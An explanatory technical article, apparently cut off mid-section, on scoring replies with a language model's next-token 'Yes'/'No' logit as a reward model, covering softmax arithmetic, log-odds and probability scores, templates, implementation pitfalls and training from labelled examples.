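# Using a language model's next-token logit as a reward score for a single reply

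## What is a reward model, and how can a next-token logit serve as one?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a candidate reply and returns a number, with a higher number meaning a better reply. AI developers use reward models when they need to judge more text than people could read, especially when training large language models. Most reward models for text are themselves language models that a developer has adapted for scoring. The usual adaptation, which *PosterReward* (2026) describes and traces to OpenAI's InstructGPT, replaces the model's word-predicting layer with a small "regression head" that outputs the score. A token-logit reward model instead keeps the word-predicting layer. The developer adds a question after the reply, such as "Is this answer correct (Yes/No)?", and uses how strongly the model favours "Yes" as its next word as the score.

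### From text to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than a hundred thousand entries. At each token the network computes a hidden state, a list of typically several thousand numbers that encodes the text up to that point. The last layer, the unembedding matrix, has one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by the hidden state, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives a single number, the logit of that row's token. Logits can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

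$$P(t)=\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Normally, software picks the next token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. To get a score, the developer can stop before the pick and read the numbers.

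### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N, which *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) describes for reasoning problems. A language model writes N candidate solutions, a reward model (which the paper calls a verifier) scores each, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. Developers also use reward models to filter data. They generate many replies, keep those with high scores and fine-tune a model on them, a procedure that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) calls rejection sampling.

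The most demanding use is reinforcement learning. Lambert describes the basic recipe in three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preference data and train a reward model on it, then optimise the language model against that reward model. The language model in the last step is called the policy. It writes replies, the reward model rates them, and the training algorithm changes the policy's weights so that highly rated replies become more likely.

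These uses place different requirements on the score. Best-of-N only requires it to rank replies to the same prompt correctly. Filtering with a single cutoff across many prompts requires a score of, say, 3 to mean roughly the same thing for every prompt. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to raise the score, so any feature that the reward model overrates tends to become more common in the policy's replies.

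A developer doesn't need a reward model for tasks where ordinary code can check the answer, such as a maths problem with one correct result or a program that must pass tests. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA, points out that such checkers cover few of the things people ask of a chatbot and can reject correct answers in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" where the reference answer is "3 hours". A language model has usually learned from pretraining that the two are equal, which is one argument for using it as the checker.

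### Asking a yes-or-no question

Zhang and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Tim cancels his $60 cable package and subscribes to streaming services instead. Netflix costs $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but he saves 20% by bundling them. How much does he save? The candidate reply gives $8 for the bundle, $18 for all the streaming and $42 for the saving. This is wrong because Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, not $10 together. The bundle therefore costs $16, the streaming total is $26 and Tim saves $34.

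To score the reply, a developer joins the problem, the reply and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" into one text and runs the model over it once. At the position after the question, the network produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary, including "Yes" and "No". The developer computes the score from these logits, so the model does not have to generate any text. In Tim's case, a good scorer would give "No" a much higher logit than "Yes". Methods for turning the logits into a score differ. Zhang and colleagues use the probability of "Yes", while the NVIDIA team subtracts the log-probability of "No" from that of "Yes".

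A classifier-style verifier, trained on correct and incorrect solutions, gave the reply about Tim a score of 0.999 out of 1. A version of the yes-or-no verifier that wrote out a check of each step before answering gave it an average of 0.0015 over several such checks. Zhang and colleagues chose the example to illustrate their method, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the verifiers are in general.

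The logit of "Yes" can carry information about quality partly because a model that predicts text well has to represent whether a statement fits what came before it. *TOPReward* (2026) relies on this alone, using a vision-language model with its pretrained weights and no training as a reward model. It gives the model a video of a robot, followed by a statement that the robot completes a given task, and uses the log-probability of the token "True" as the reward. It uses "True" because, of the candidate tokens tested, that one showed the largest gap in average probability between successes and failures. Zhang and colleagues instead fine-tune their model to produce "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after incorrect ones.

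Sampling the model's answer and recording only the word discards most of the information useful for ranking, as *Auditing the Judge* (2026) notes, because a sampled verdict carries one bit and produces many ties. For example, if five replies in a best-of-8 procedure receive the verdict "Yes", the verdicts can't be used to rank those five, but probabilities of 0.97, 0.91, 0.83, 0.72 and 0.64 can.

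The method requires access to the model's logits. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), which describes a verifier that reads the logits of scoring tokens, lists this as a limitation because several frontier models are available only through interfaces that withhold logits. Other interfaces give partial access, such as the commercial one used in *Auditing the Judge*, which returns log-probabilities for only the top 20 tokens.

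### Three choices that the names run together

The literature has no settled name for this design. Zhang and colleagues call theirs a generative verifier, while the NVIDIA team calls its one-token Yes/No scorer a scalar reward model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, classify models that use a token probability as the reward as "semi-scalar", between scalar and generative. It helps to compare these models by how many replies they read at once, what their training labels represent, and where in the network the score comes from, rather than by name.

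In pointwise scoring, the model scores one reply without reference to any other, while a pairwise judge reads two replies together and picks the better one. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, calls pointwise scoring the most widely used pattern. *RewardAnything* (2025) gives the computation for n replies as proportional to n for pointwise scoring and to n² for pairwise comparison. For 16 replies, pointwise scoring takes 16 readings and comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 if the judge reads each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the reply shown first. *RewardAnything* also argues that pointwise scoring overlooks relative differences between replies. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), another survey, describes pointwise models as suited to tasks that need a separate score for each reply, and pairwise models as suited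 to tasks where only the comparison matters.

(The word "pointwise" itself needs some care. Liu and colleagues apply it to any model that gives every reply its own score, even if the model has read all the replies side by side.)

A label can describe one reply (correct or incorrect, clear or unclear) or rank one reply above another. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA prefer labels that describe one reply, partly because people write feedback that way. A restaurant review, for example, is mostly about that restaurant, and much less often compares it explicitly with a named rival. They also prefer two values to a five-point scale because annotators disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4. Part of the appeal of comparisons is that they avoid that disagreement too.

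The kind of reward model depends on the form in which the labels enter training. A developer may start with solutions marked correct or incorrect, pair each correct one with an incorrect one for the same problem, and train on the pairs. Lambert points out that the result is still a Bradley-Terry reward model, even though the original labels marked correctness.

The standard reward model has a scalar head, a small added layer that maps the hidden state at the last token of the reply to one number. *Reward Auditor* (2025) writes this head as a single linear projection, which multiplies the hidden state by a list of weights. The logit for "Yes" is computed in a very similar way, with the row for "Yes" in the unembedding matrix as the weights. The scalar head usually starts from random weights and has to learn its task from the reward data, whereas the row for "Yes" already reflects what the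 model learned about that word in pretraining. The appended question also changes the hidden state by making the next token an answer about the reply.

Some designs fall between a separate scalar head and a next-token logit read after a written question. Lambert recounts that the verifier in the original 2021 GSM8K paper had a scalar head, consisting of one gain and one bias, which operated on the logits from the unembedding layer. The classifier that was wrong about Tim's savings uses the logit of a special vocabulary token, with no written question.

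Reading a score from a token's logit, unlike reading it from a scalar head, requires the model to be about to give its answer at that position. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested this on pairwise judges. Three judges from the Qwen3 family failed to open with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, compared with under 3% for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. On pairs without an opening verdict, a choice forced from the first token's logits mostly favored whichever reply came first, and it flipped in 89.7% of cases when the two replies were swapped. When the judges were allowed to finish writing, the flip rate was 47.5%. Overall accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so the problem mainly affected measurements of position bias. Scoring a single reply involves no ordering, but it presumably also depends on a prompt after which "Yes"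 or "No" is the natural next token.

### Four common designs

| Design | Replies read at once | What the training labels say | Where the number is read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-logit reward model | One | Usually that the reply is good or bad | Logit or probability of an answer token such as "Yes" |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | One | Which of two replies is better | Scalar head |
| Pairwise judge | Two | Which of two replies is better | The token "A" or "B", or its probability |
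| Judge that writes a grade | Usually one | Often nothing, as developers prompt an existing model | Digits in the text the model writes |

A Bradley-Terry reward model scores one reply at a time, even though it is trained on pairs. During training, the developer runs the same model separately on the preferred and rejected replies, so neither run includes the other reply's text. A loss function then compares the two scores and pushes the preferred reply's score above the other. After training, the developer can give the model a single prompt and reply and get a score back, just as with a token-logit reward model. Comparisons can therefore shape the weights of a model that never reads two replies together, which weakens the complaint that pointwise scoring ignores relative differences.

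A pairwise judge cannot score a single reply directly, since it needs a second reply to compare with. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) therefore has a language model write a reference reply. The judge compares the candidate with the reference in both orders, and the candidate's score is the average probability that it wins. This score depends partly on how good the reference is.

The judge that writes a grade is the easiest of the four to set up. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) includes a sample prompt for a brief justification followed by a score from 1 to 10. In *Voting with the Graph* (2025), a program extracts such a grade from the judge's text and uses it directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. If the program finds no valid grade, it substitutes a 5. With only ten possible grades, ties are common. Liu and colleagues reduce the problem by sampling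 several judgements and adding up the grades, but this takes more computation. A token's logit varies continuously, so it separates replies more finely in a single run.

*You Only Judge Once* (2026) uses another combination: it places N replies in one text, applies a small two-layer head to the hidden state at the end of each reply, and trains on labels that mark the best reply. Its scores come from a scalar head, as in a Bradley-Terry reward model, but the network has already processed the earlier replies when it scores each later one.

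## How is the score computed from the prompt and the logits?

The computation starts with a template, a fixed text with gaps for the prompt, the reply and sometimes the criterion. *ZYN* (Gallego, 2023) uses the word "Text:", the text under review, a yes-or-no question and the word "Response:". Wang and colleagues start with the whole conversation, then add an instruction to judge the reply against one named criterion, such as "clarity of expression", and to answer only Yes or No. Because the criterion fills a gap in the template, a developer can use the same model to score a reply for clarity and then for accuracy.

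The developer then formats the filled template as a user's turn in a chat, because chat models learn from text in which special tokens mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The developer also adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so that the next token is the first token of the assistant's answer. Without that marker, the model predicts what follows the user's words, and the logit of "Yes" there has little to do with a verdict. The software reports no error when the marker is missing, because every position has a logit for every token.

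The network then processes the text in a forward pass, a single run through all its layers. This produces a row of logits at every position, but the score uses only the last row. Developers often run several replies of different lengths together, and the software adds padding tokens to the shorter texts. If the padding comes at the end, the program must read the logits at the last real token, not at the last position.

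Gallego's program does all this in about twenty lines of Python. The scoring model is Flan-T5, which follows instructions but isn't a chat model, so the template needs no turn markers. The program fills in the template, generates one token and discards it. It keeps the logits for that step, looks up the entries for "Yes" and "No" and computes the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". The scoring is "zero-shot", which means Flan-T5 gets no training for the task.

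### Why the raw "Yes" logit can mislead

The simplest possible score is the logit of "Yes" on its own. Its weakness follows from the softmax function. If every logit rises by the same constant $c$, the probabilities stay the same:

$$\frac{e^{z_t+c}}{\sum_i e^{z_i+c}}=\frac{e^{c}\,e^{z_t}}{e^{c}\sum_i e^{z_i}}=\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

Next-token training adjusts a language model through these probabilities, so it doesn't by itself fix the overall level of the logits, which can differ between two replies. For example, if all rows of the unembedding matrix share a component, a hidden state with more of that component raises every logit. A higher "Yes" logit may therefore mean that "Yes" is more probable, or only that all the logits are higher.

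Suppose a model gives reply A logits of 21 for "Yes" and 18 for "No", and gives reply B logits of 22 and 21. To simplify the arithmetic, let all other tokens count as one token with a logit of 17 for both replies.

| Score | Formula | Range | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | $z_{\text{Yes}}$ | Unlimited | 21 | 22 |
| P(Yes) over the whole vocabulary | $e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}/\sum_i e^{z_i}$ | 0 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
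| Two-way probability | $e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}/(e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{No}}})$ | 0 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Log-odds score | $z_{\text{Yes}}-z_{\text{No}}$ | Unlimited | 3 | 1 |
| P(Yes) minus P(No) | Both over the whole vocabulary | −1 to 1 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

B has the higher raw logit, but A comes first on every other score. For A, "Yes" is about 20 times as probable as "No", while for B it is less than 3 times as probable. Adding 5 to all of A's logits would lift its raw score to 26 and put it ahead of B, although none of its probabilities would change. In the log-odds score the constant cancels:

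$$(z_{\text{Yes}}+c)-(z_{\text{No}}+c)=z_{\text{Yes}}-z_{\text{No}}$$

A developer can train a single logit so that its level carries meaning. Zhang and colleagues' baseline classifier passes the logit of one special token through the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the training loss depends directly on the result. Shifting that logit changes the loss, so training fixes its level. The logit of an ordinary word such as "Yes" normally affects the loss only through the softmax.

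### Which probability, and on what scale?

The yes-or-no verifier of Zhang and colleagues uses the probability of "Yes" over the whole vocabulary. Gallego uses the two-way probability, which is computed over only "Yes" and "No". This has the form of a Bradley-Terry comparison, as Gallego points out, but it compares two answers about one reply rather than two replies.

The whole-vocabulary probability equals the two-way probability multiplied by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". It therefore falls when the model is likely to start its answer with another word, regardless of the reply's quality. Suppose reply C gets 0.30 for "Yes", 0.02 for "No" and 0.68 for other openings such as "The", while reply D gets 0.55 for "Yes" and 0.40 for "No". The whole-vocabulary score ranks D first (0.55 against 0.30), but the two-way score ranks C first (0.94 against 0.58).

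Neither ranking is right in general. For C, "Yes" and "No" together have only 32% of the probability, and the two-way score ignores the rest. The score would still be 0.75 if "Yes" had a probability of 0.0003 and "No" had 0.0001, even though the model would almost certainly write something else. Training the model to answer only "Yes" or "No" removes most of the difference between the two scores, since P(No) is then approximately 1 − P(Yes), as Wang and colleagues note.

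Wang and colleagues use the log-odds score. A developer can compute it from logits or, if an interface doesn't return them, from log-probabilities. The softmax denominator is the same for "Yes" and "No", so it cancels when the developer subtracts one log-probability from the other. If the model generally leans towards "Yes", this mostly raises all the scores together and so has little effect on a ranking.

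The two-way probability $p$ is the sigmoid of the log-odds score, so both put replies in the same order, and best-of-N with a single question picks the same reply with either. The spacing between replies differs, however. Going from $p=0.50$ to $p=0.60$ adds 0.41 to the log-odds score, whereas going from 0.990 to 0.999 adds 2.31. The slope of the log-odds score with respect to $p$ is $1/(p(1-p))$, which is 4 at $p=0.5$ and about 101 at $p=0.99$.

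This spacing matters when a developer averages scores over several questions, because averaging log-odds can let one very confident "Yes" outweigh a clear failure on another question. Suppose reply E has a two-way probability of 0.999 for accuracy and 0.30 for clarity, while reply F has 0.80 for both. F ranks higher by average probability (0.80 to 0.65), but E ranks higher by average log-odds (3.0 to 1.4).

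The scale also matters in reinforcement learning, which depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order. Gallego therefore treats the choice of scale as a setting to tune for each task. The options include the two-way probability, the log-odds, and a rescaled probability, made by subtracting one constant from the two-way probability and multiplying the result by a second constant. With constants of 0.5 and 10, the rescaled reward runs from −5 to 5.

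### More than two answers

Some questions don't apply to some replies. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule about sexual harassment and a prompt about putting out a workplace fire. If the template allows a third answer, such as "not applicable", the developer can use P(Yes) − P(No) as the score. Suppose the probabilities are 0.05 for "Yes", 0.02 for "No" and 0.93 for "not applicable". The difference is 0.03, which is close to the neutral score of zero. The two-way probability, P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), is 0.71, as if the reply had mostly passed. When "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers, the difference equals 2P(Yes) − 1 and ranks replies exactly as P(Yes) does.

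Another way to deal with irrelevant questions is to avoid asking them. Li and colleagues start from a pool of 100 safety rules and train a small model to select five for each pair of replies. It learns to select rules that are relevant to the prompt and on which the two replies differ most. Llama3-70B then rates each reply from 0 to 1 on the five rules, and the reply with the higher average becomes the preferred one in the training data for another reward model. (A difference between two probabilities runs from −1 to 1, so a developer who wanted it on this scale would add 1 and halve the result.)

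The resulting reward model scored 95.1 on the safety part of RewardBench, a benchmark of preferred and rejected replies. It scored 93.3 with five randomly chosen rules and 93.9 when it averaged over all 100 rules. The gain came mainly from 136 questions that a model should refuse to answer. On harmless questions with alarming words, the version with selected rules scored 93.2, lower than all five alternatives that Li and colleagues tried. Selecting the rules evidently changes which mistakes the scorer makes, as well as how many.

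Grades allow still more answers. Instead of letting the model write a digit and recording it, a developer can read the probabilities of all the digit tokens and compute the expected grade:

$$E=\frac{\sum_g g\,P(g)}{\sum_g P(g)}$$

Here $g$ runs over the permitted grades. Suppose that on a scale of 1 to 5 one reply has probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30 for grades 3, 4 and 5, and another has 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05. The most likely grade is 4 for both, but the expected grades are 4.2 and 3.7. The two-way probability is a special case of this formula in which "Yes" counts as 1 and "No" as 0.

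The expected grade doesn't show how the probability is spread across grades, since an even split between 1 and 5 gives the same result as a certain 3. Scales that go up to 10 can also cause a problem, because some tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) split numbers into single digits. The grade "10" then begins with the same token as the grade "1", so the probability of that token mixes the best grade with the worst. A scale of 1 to 5 avoids this.

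Recording only the written grade can reduce accuracy. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models adapt to what different users ask for. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the scorer, a written grade from 1 to 10 ranked the right reply higher in 43.8% of pairs, which is below the 50% expected from random choice. The log-probability of "YES" from the same model did so in 66.8%. Ties probably explain much of the gap, because *RMGAP* counts a tie as an error and whole-number grades often tie. The two prompts also contained different questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the formula.

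### What the early zero-shot experiments found

In preliminary tests, Gallego used the raw "Yes" logit as the reward for training a policy, and training soon collapsed. Raising the "Yes" logit also raised the logits of related tokens such as "No", so the reward no longer guided the policy towards the intended kind of text. For example, if "Yes" rose from 21 to 25 while "No" rose from 18 to 24, the raw reward would rise by 4, but the log-odds score ("Yes" minus "No") would fall from 3 to 1. Gallego gives no figures for the preliminary tests, so they don't show how common the problem is.

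The main experiments used the two-way probability. In one, small language models wrote film reviews, and Flan-T5-large answered whether each review was positive and whether it was too repetitive. For the repetition question, "No" counted as the good answer. Training on the average of the two scores raised positive sentiment, as measured by a separate sentiment classifier, from 0.59 to 0.99 for GPT-2 and from 0.61 to 0.99 for GPT-Neo-1.3B.

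A similar experiment used a prompt asking whether a text contained toxic speech and trained the policy to avoid such speech. Pythia-410M's average score fell from 0.13 before training to 0.02 afterwards on one independent hate-speech classifier, and from 0.07 to 0.02 on another. GPT-Neo-1.3B's average fell from 0.08 to 0.05 on the first classifier and from 0.10 to 0.03 on the second.

Other attributes, such as whether a review sounds professional or dwells on boring characters, had no ready-made classifier. Gallego compared the scores for three of these attributes with ratings from GPT-3.5-turbo and found rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, where 1 would mean an identical order. This agreement is moderate, and GPT-3.5-turbo could make some of the same errors as the scorer because both are language models.

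An experiment on gun ownership provides weaker evidence. The scorer judged whether the AI was against guns, and a second run reversed the sign of the reward to train a policy in the opposite direction. The average probability of "against" started at 0.39 and moved to 0.72 in one run and 0.14 in the other. The same scorer supplied both the reward and these figures, and the evaluation used only three questions. The results show that a policy can learn to raise or lower the score, but not that its answers express the intended opinion.

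One experiment compared a score based on "Yes" alone with a score that also used "No". XGen-7B wrote 500 film reviews, and a search procedure sorted them into cells by sentiment and topic. Measuring sentiment from the "Yes" token alone filled 73 cells with a total quality score of 640, while using the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" filled 76 cells with a total of 770. The texts that Gallego prints as the most negative under the "Yes"-only score aren't reviews. One is an apology for being unable to write a negative review, and two are requests for more information about the film. This is probably because neither "Yes" nor "No" is a natural answer to whether such a text is positive, so "Yes" gets a low score, which the procedure treats as negative sentiment. The comparison also changed the number of sentiment questions from one to eight, so the improvement can't be attributed to the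 "No" token alone.

### Where implementations go wrong

A vocabulary usually has separate entries for "Yes", "yes", "YES", and "Yes" with a space in front. The end of the template determines which of them gets most of the probability. After "Response:", the next token naturally begins with a space, but at the start of an assistant's turn it usually doesn't. A program that reads the wrong entry still returns a number, and often a plausible ranking, so the mistake is easy to miss. To avoid it, the program can add up the probabilities of all the variants of "Yes", do the same for "No", and compute the score from the two totals. It also helps to list the most likely next tokens for a sample of replies. If the answer tokens don't account for nearly all of the probability, the template probably needs changing.

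When an answer takes up several tokens, its probability is the product of the token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it, so its log-probability is the sum of theirs. Zhou and Li instead take the mean log-probability of the tokens in "YES". If every reply is scored on the same answer, averaging changes only the scale of the scores and not the ranking, because the number of tokens is always the same. But it matters when the score compares two answers of different lengths. If "YES" consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.60 and 0.98, and "NO" is one token with probability 0.40, adding the log-probabilities gives a log-odds score of 0.39, while averaging them gives 0.65. Reading only the first token risks counting other answers, since "Incorrect" may begin with the token "In", which many of them share. It is simplest to choose single-token answers.

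Some interfaces return log-probabilities for only part of the vocabulary, which may not include "Yes" or "No". Wang and colleagues ran one of their scorers, which reasons in writing before it answers, in vLLM, software that returned at most the 20 highest log-probabilities. If either "Yes" or "No" was missing from those 20, they set the reward to −50. They say this rule is easy to implement and penalises very low log-probabilities for either answer.

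The rule gives a reply −50 whichever answer is missing from the list. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.9999 and "No" is missing, the reply receives −50 even though its true log-odds score is very high. This is probably rare, since "No" is usually among the most likely alternatives to "Yes". A missing token can't be more probable than the last one on the list, so a developer could instead use the last token's probability as an upper bound. If the twentieth and last token has a probability of one in ten million, the log-odds score in this example is at least 16.

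Sampling settings can change the score too. Language models often divide all logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax, and some software reports probabilities after this step. At a temperature of 0.5, reply A's log-odds score of 3 becomes 6. The ranking by log-odds stays the same if every reply is scored at the same temperature, but a cutoff that a developer chose at another temperature may accept different replies.

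Gallego's program exponentiates both logits before dividing. In 16-bit half precision, this would fail on reply A's logits of 21 and 18, because the largest number the format can represent is 65,504, which is less than $e^{12}$. Subtracting the logits first and then applying the sigmoid gives the same probability without the large numbers. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, can represent much larger numbers, but between 16 and 32 it stores them only in steps of 0.125. Two replies with slightly different scores can then tie, unless the software computes the final logits in 32 bits.

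## How is such a scorer trained, and from what labels?

A developer can use a token-logit reward model without training it to score replies, as Gallego did with Flan-T5. An instruction-tuned model, which has been trained on examples to follow written requests, usually answers a yes-or-no question with "Yes" or "No". Its pretraining also lets it tell many good replies from bad ones. But it hasn't been trained on examples of what counts as good for the specific task, or of the mistakes that a particular policy tends to make.

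In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of training on such examples. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, to solve competition problems. One version was also trained to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution was correct, while the other was only asked that question at test time. For both versions, the score was the probability of "Yes", with no written reasoning before it. With 512 sampled solutions per problem, verification training raised accuracy by 4% on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, and by more than 10% on physics questions, which were outside the training data. Better scoring probably explains only part of the gain, because the version with verification training was also right more often on a single attempt.

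A more capable model doesn't necessarily make up for missing training. On grade-school maths, Zhang and colleagues found that a prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro was a worse verifier than the weaker Gemma models they had trained. (Both wrote out their reasoning before answering.)

### Cross-entropy on "Yes" and "No"

To make a training example, the developer fills in the template and appends the correct answer token. The usual fine-tuning loss, next-token cross-entropy, is the negative log of the probability the model gives that token, which is −log P(Yes) for a good reply and −log P(No) for a bad one.

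Let $s=z_{\text{Yes}}-z_{\text{No}}$ be the log-odds score and let $m$ be the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The two-way probability of "Yes" is $\sigma(s)$, so its probability over the whole vocabulary is $m\,\sigma(s)$. The loss for a good reply therefore splits into two terms:

$$-\log P(\text{Yes})=-\log\sigma(s)-\log m$$

For a bad reply, $\sigma(-s)$ replaces $\sigma(s)$. The first term is the loss of logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The second term depends only on the total probability of words other than "Yes" and "No", and it approaches 0 as $m$ approaches 1.

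Before training, the second term can be larger than the first. Suppose reply C from the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.30 for "Yes" and 0.02 for "No", is good. Its loss is 1.20, of which 1.14 comes from the second term. The first training steps on such examples mostly teach the model to answer with one of the two words. Once it does so reliably, nearly all of the remaining loss depends on how well it tells good replies from bad.

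### The scalar head already in the vocabulary

Let $h$ be the last hidden state, and let $u_{\text{Yes}}$ and $u_{\text{No}}$ be the two words' rows in the unembedding matrix. The log-odds score is then

$$s=u_{\text{Yes}}\cdot h-u_{\text{No}}\cdot h=(u_{\text{Yes}}-u_{\text{No}})\cdot h$$

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) write the score of an ordinary reward model in the same form, $u\cdot h$, where $u$ is the scalar head's weights. The "Yes" row of a language model's unembedding matrix minus the "No" row can therefore serve as a scalar head. After training, a developer could keep only this difference, discard the unembedding matrix and get the same scores.

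### One labelled example in numbers

When "Yes" and "No" have nearly all the probability, the derivative of the loss with respect to $s$ is $p-y$, where $p$ is the probability of "Yes" and $y$ is 1 for a good reply and 0 for a bad one.

Suppose a toy model has the hidden state $h=(2,-1)$, with $u_{\text{Yes}}=(1,\,0.5)$ and $u_{\text{No}}=(0.2,\,0.9)$. The logits are 1.5 and −0.5, so the score is $s=2$ and the probability of "Yes" is $p=0.88$. If the reply is bad, the loss is 2.13 and its derivative with respect to $s$ is 0.88. Multiplying by $h$ gives a gradient of (1.76, −0.88) for the "Yes" row and the opposite for the "No" row. A training step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the rows to (0.824, 0.588) and (0.376, 0.812). The score falls from 2 to 1.12, and the probability of "Yes" from 0.88 to 0.75. If the reply had been good, the derivative would have been −0.12, and the step would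 have been about seven times smaller.

The hidden state also has a gradient, $(p-y)(u_{\text{Yes}}-u_{\text{No}})$, which is about (0.70, −0.35) here. Training passes this gradient back through all the earlier layers, so the network can learn to represent, say, an arithmetic slip more distinctly. Changing only the two rows could not do this.

The step also changes the scores of other replies. Razin and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which the hidden states stay fixed and only the unembedding matrix learns. If "Yes" and "No" hold all the probability, their result implies that one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the score of another reply, with hidden state $\bar h$, by

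$$\Delta \bar s=2\eta\,(y-p)\,(h\cdot\bar h)$$

Training on a bad reply lowers the score of any reply whose hidden state points in a similar direction, even if the two share few words. For such a similar reply, P(Yes) over the whole vocabulary can rise even though the log-odds score falls. This can happen while other tokens still hold much of the probability, because training that raises "No" also lowers openings such as "The", and some of the probability this frees can go to "Yes".

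### Earlier versions in search and maths

Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2020), in *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, fine-tuned Google's language model T5 to rank search results. Their system, monoT5, reads a query, a document and the word "Relevant:", and is trained to continue with "true" for relevant documents and "false" for the rest. It ranks documents by the probability of "true" when only those two words are considered. Ranking by the raw "true" logit, or by the probability of "true" over the whole vocabulary, gave retrieval results close to zero. The raw logit's failure is unsurprising, because ordinary training doesn't fix the level of a single logit. The failure of the whole-vocabulary probability is harder to explain, since the two words should hold nearly all of the probability after training, and the paper doesn't explain it.

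Nogueira and his co-authors also tested whether the meaning of the answer words matters by retraining T5-base with other pairs of words and measuring the mean reciprocal rank. This metric averages a score for each query, which is 1 if the highest-ranked relevant passage is in first place, 1/2 if it is in second place and so on, with 0 for anything below tenth.

| Word for relevant / not relevant | 20,000 training examples | All training examples |
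|---|---|---|
| true / false | 0.261 | 0.355 |
| false / true | 0.235 | 0.340 |
| apple / orange | 0.234 | 0.358 |
| hot / cold | 0.216 | 0.353 |
| hot / orange | 0.212 | 0.351 |
| Meaningless fragments "ab" / "de" | 0.151 | 0.348 |

With 20,000 examples, "true" and "false" did clearly better than any other pair, and the meaningless fragments did worse than plain keyword search (0.184). With the full data, which included about 500,000 pairs of a query and a relevant passage, the choice of answer words made little difference. What the model learned about the answer words in pretraining seems to help when labels are scarce. The same paper found that after 2,000 examples T5 scored 0.238, while BERT, an older model with a randomly initialised classification layer, scored 0.127. That comparison is less informative because the two models differ in pretraining as well as in their final layer.

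*RankT5* (2022) later ranked documents by the raw logit of a reserved token with no meaning. This method scored 0.4277 on the same measure, compared with 0.4230 for "true". The raw logit works there because the training loss applies to it directly.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, also used a reserved token to score solutions that a language model had written. Their verifier was a GPT-3 model that read a problem and a solution, with no question at the end. The score was the reserved token's logit, scaled and shifted by the gain and bias mentioned earlier. The other logits still predicted text, so the same network could learn both to judge and to write solutions.

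Cobbe and his co-authors first fine-tuned a generator on the GSM8K training problems for only two epochs, or passes through the data, because longer training made its solutions less varied. They then sampled 100 solutions per problem and labeled each as correct or incorrect by its final answer. Finally, they trained the verifier on these labeled solutions for one epoch. The default loss was the squared difference between the score and the 0-or-1 label, and switching to cross-entropy had a negligible effect.

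This verifier learned to predict the label after every token of the solution, unlike a scorer that reads one logit after a question. Cobbe and colleagues compared it with a version that predicted only at the end. The end-only version learned faster at first but soon overfitted, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, brought the end-only version to a level similar to that of the every-token version. A yes-or-no scorer trained on one token per reply may also overfit.

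In a closely related design, *LaSeR* (2025) takes its score from the log-probability of a chosen token at the end of the reply and trains that score, again with a squared error, to match an answer checker's verdict. The same reinforcement learning run also trains the model to solve the problems.

### The recipe of Generative Verifiers

Zhang and colleagues replaced the reserved token with a written question and an ordinary word. For GSM8K, they sampled 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 training problems and kept at most 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions per problem. For two simpler tasks, they built about 100,000 examples of sorting words alphabetically and about 50,000 of joining the last letters of words.

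The training data was half "Yes" and half "No". If 90% of the examples were "Yes", a model could reach a loss of 0.33 by giving "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for every reply, so learning to tell replies apart would reduce the loss by less. With balanced data, a model that ignores the reply can't get the loss below 0.69. Balancing shifts the log-odds scores by a roughly constant amount, so it hardly affects rankings, but a probability of 0.8 then applies to a half-and-half mix of replies rather than the original mix.

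The full loss adds a second task:

$$L=L_{\text{verify}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{correct}}$$

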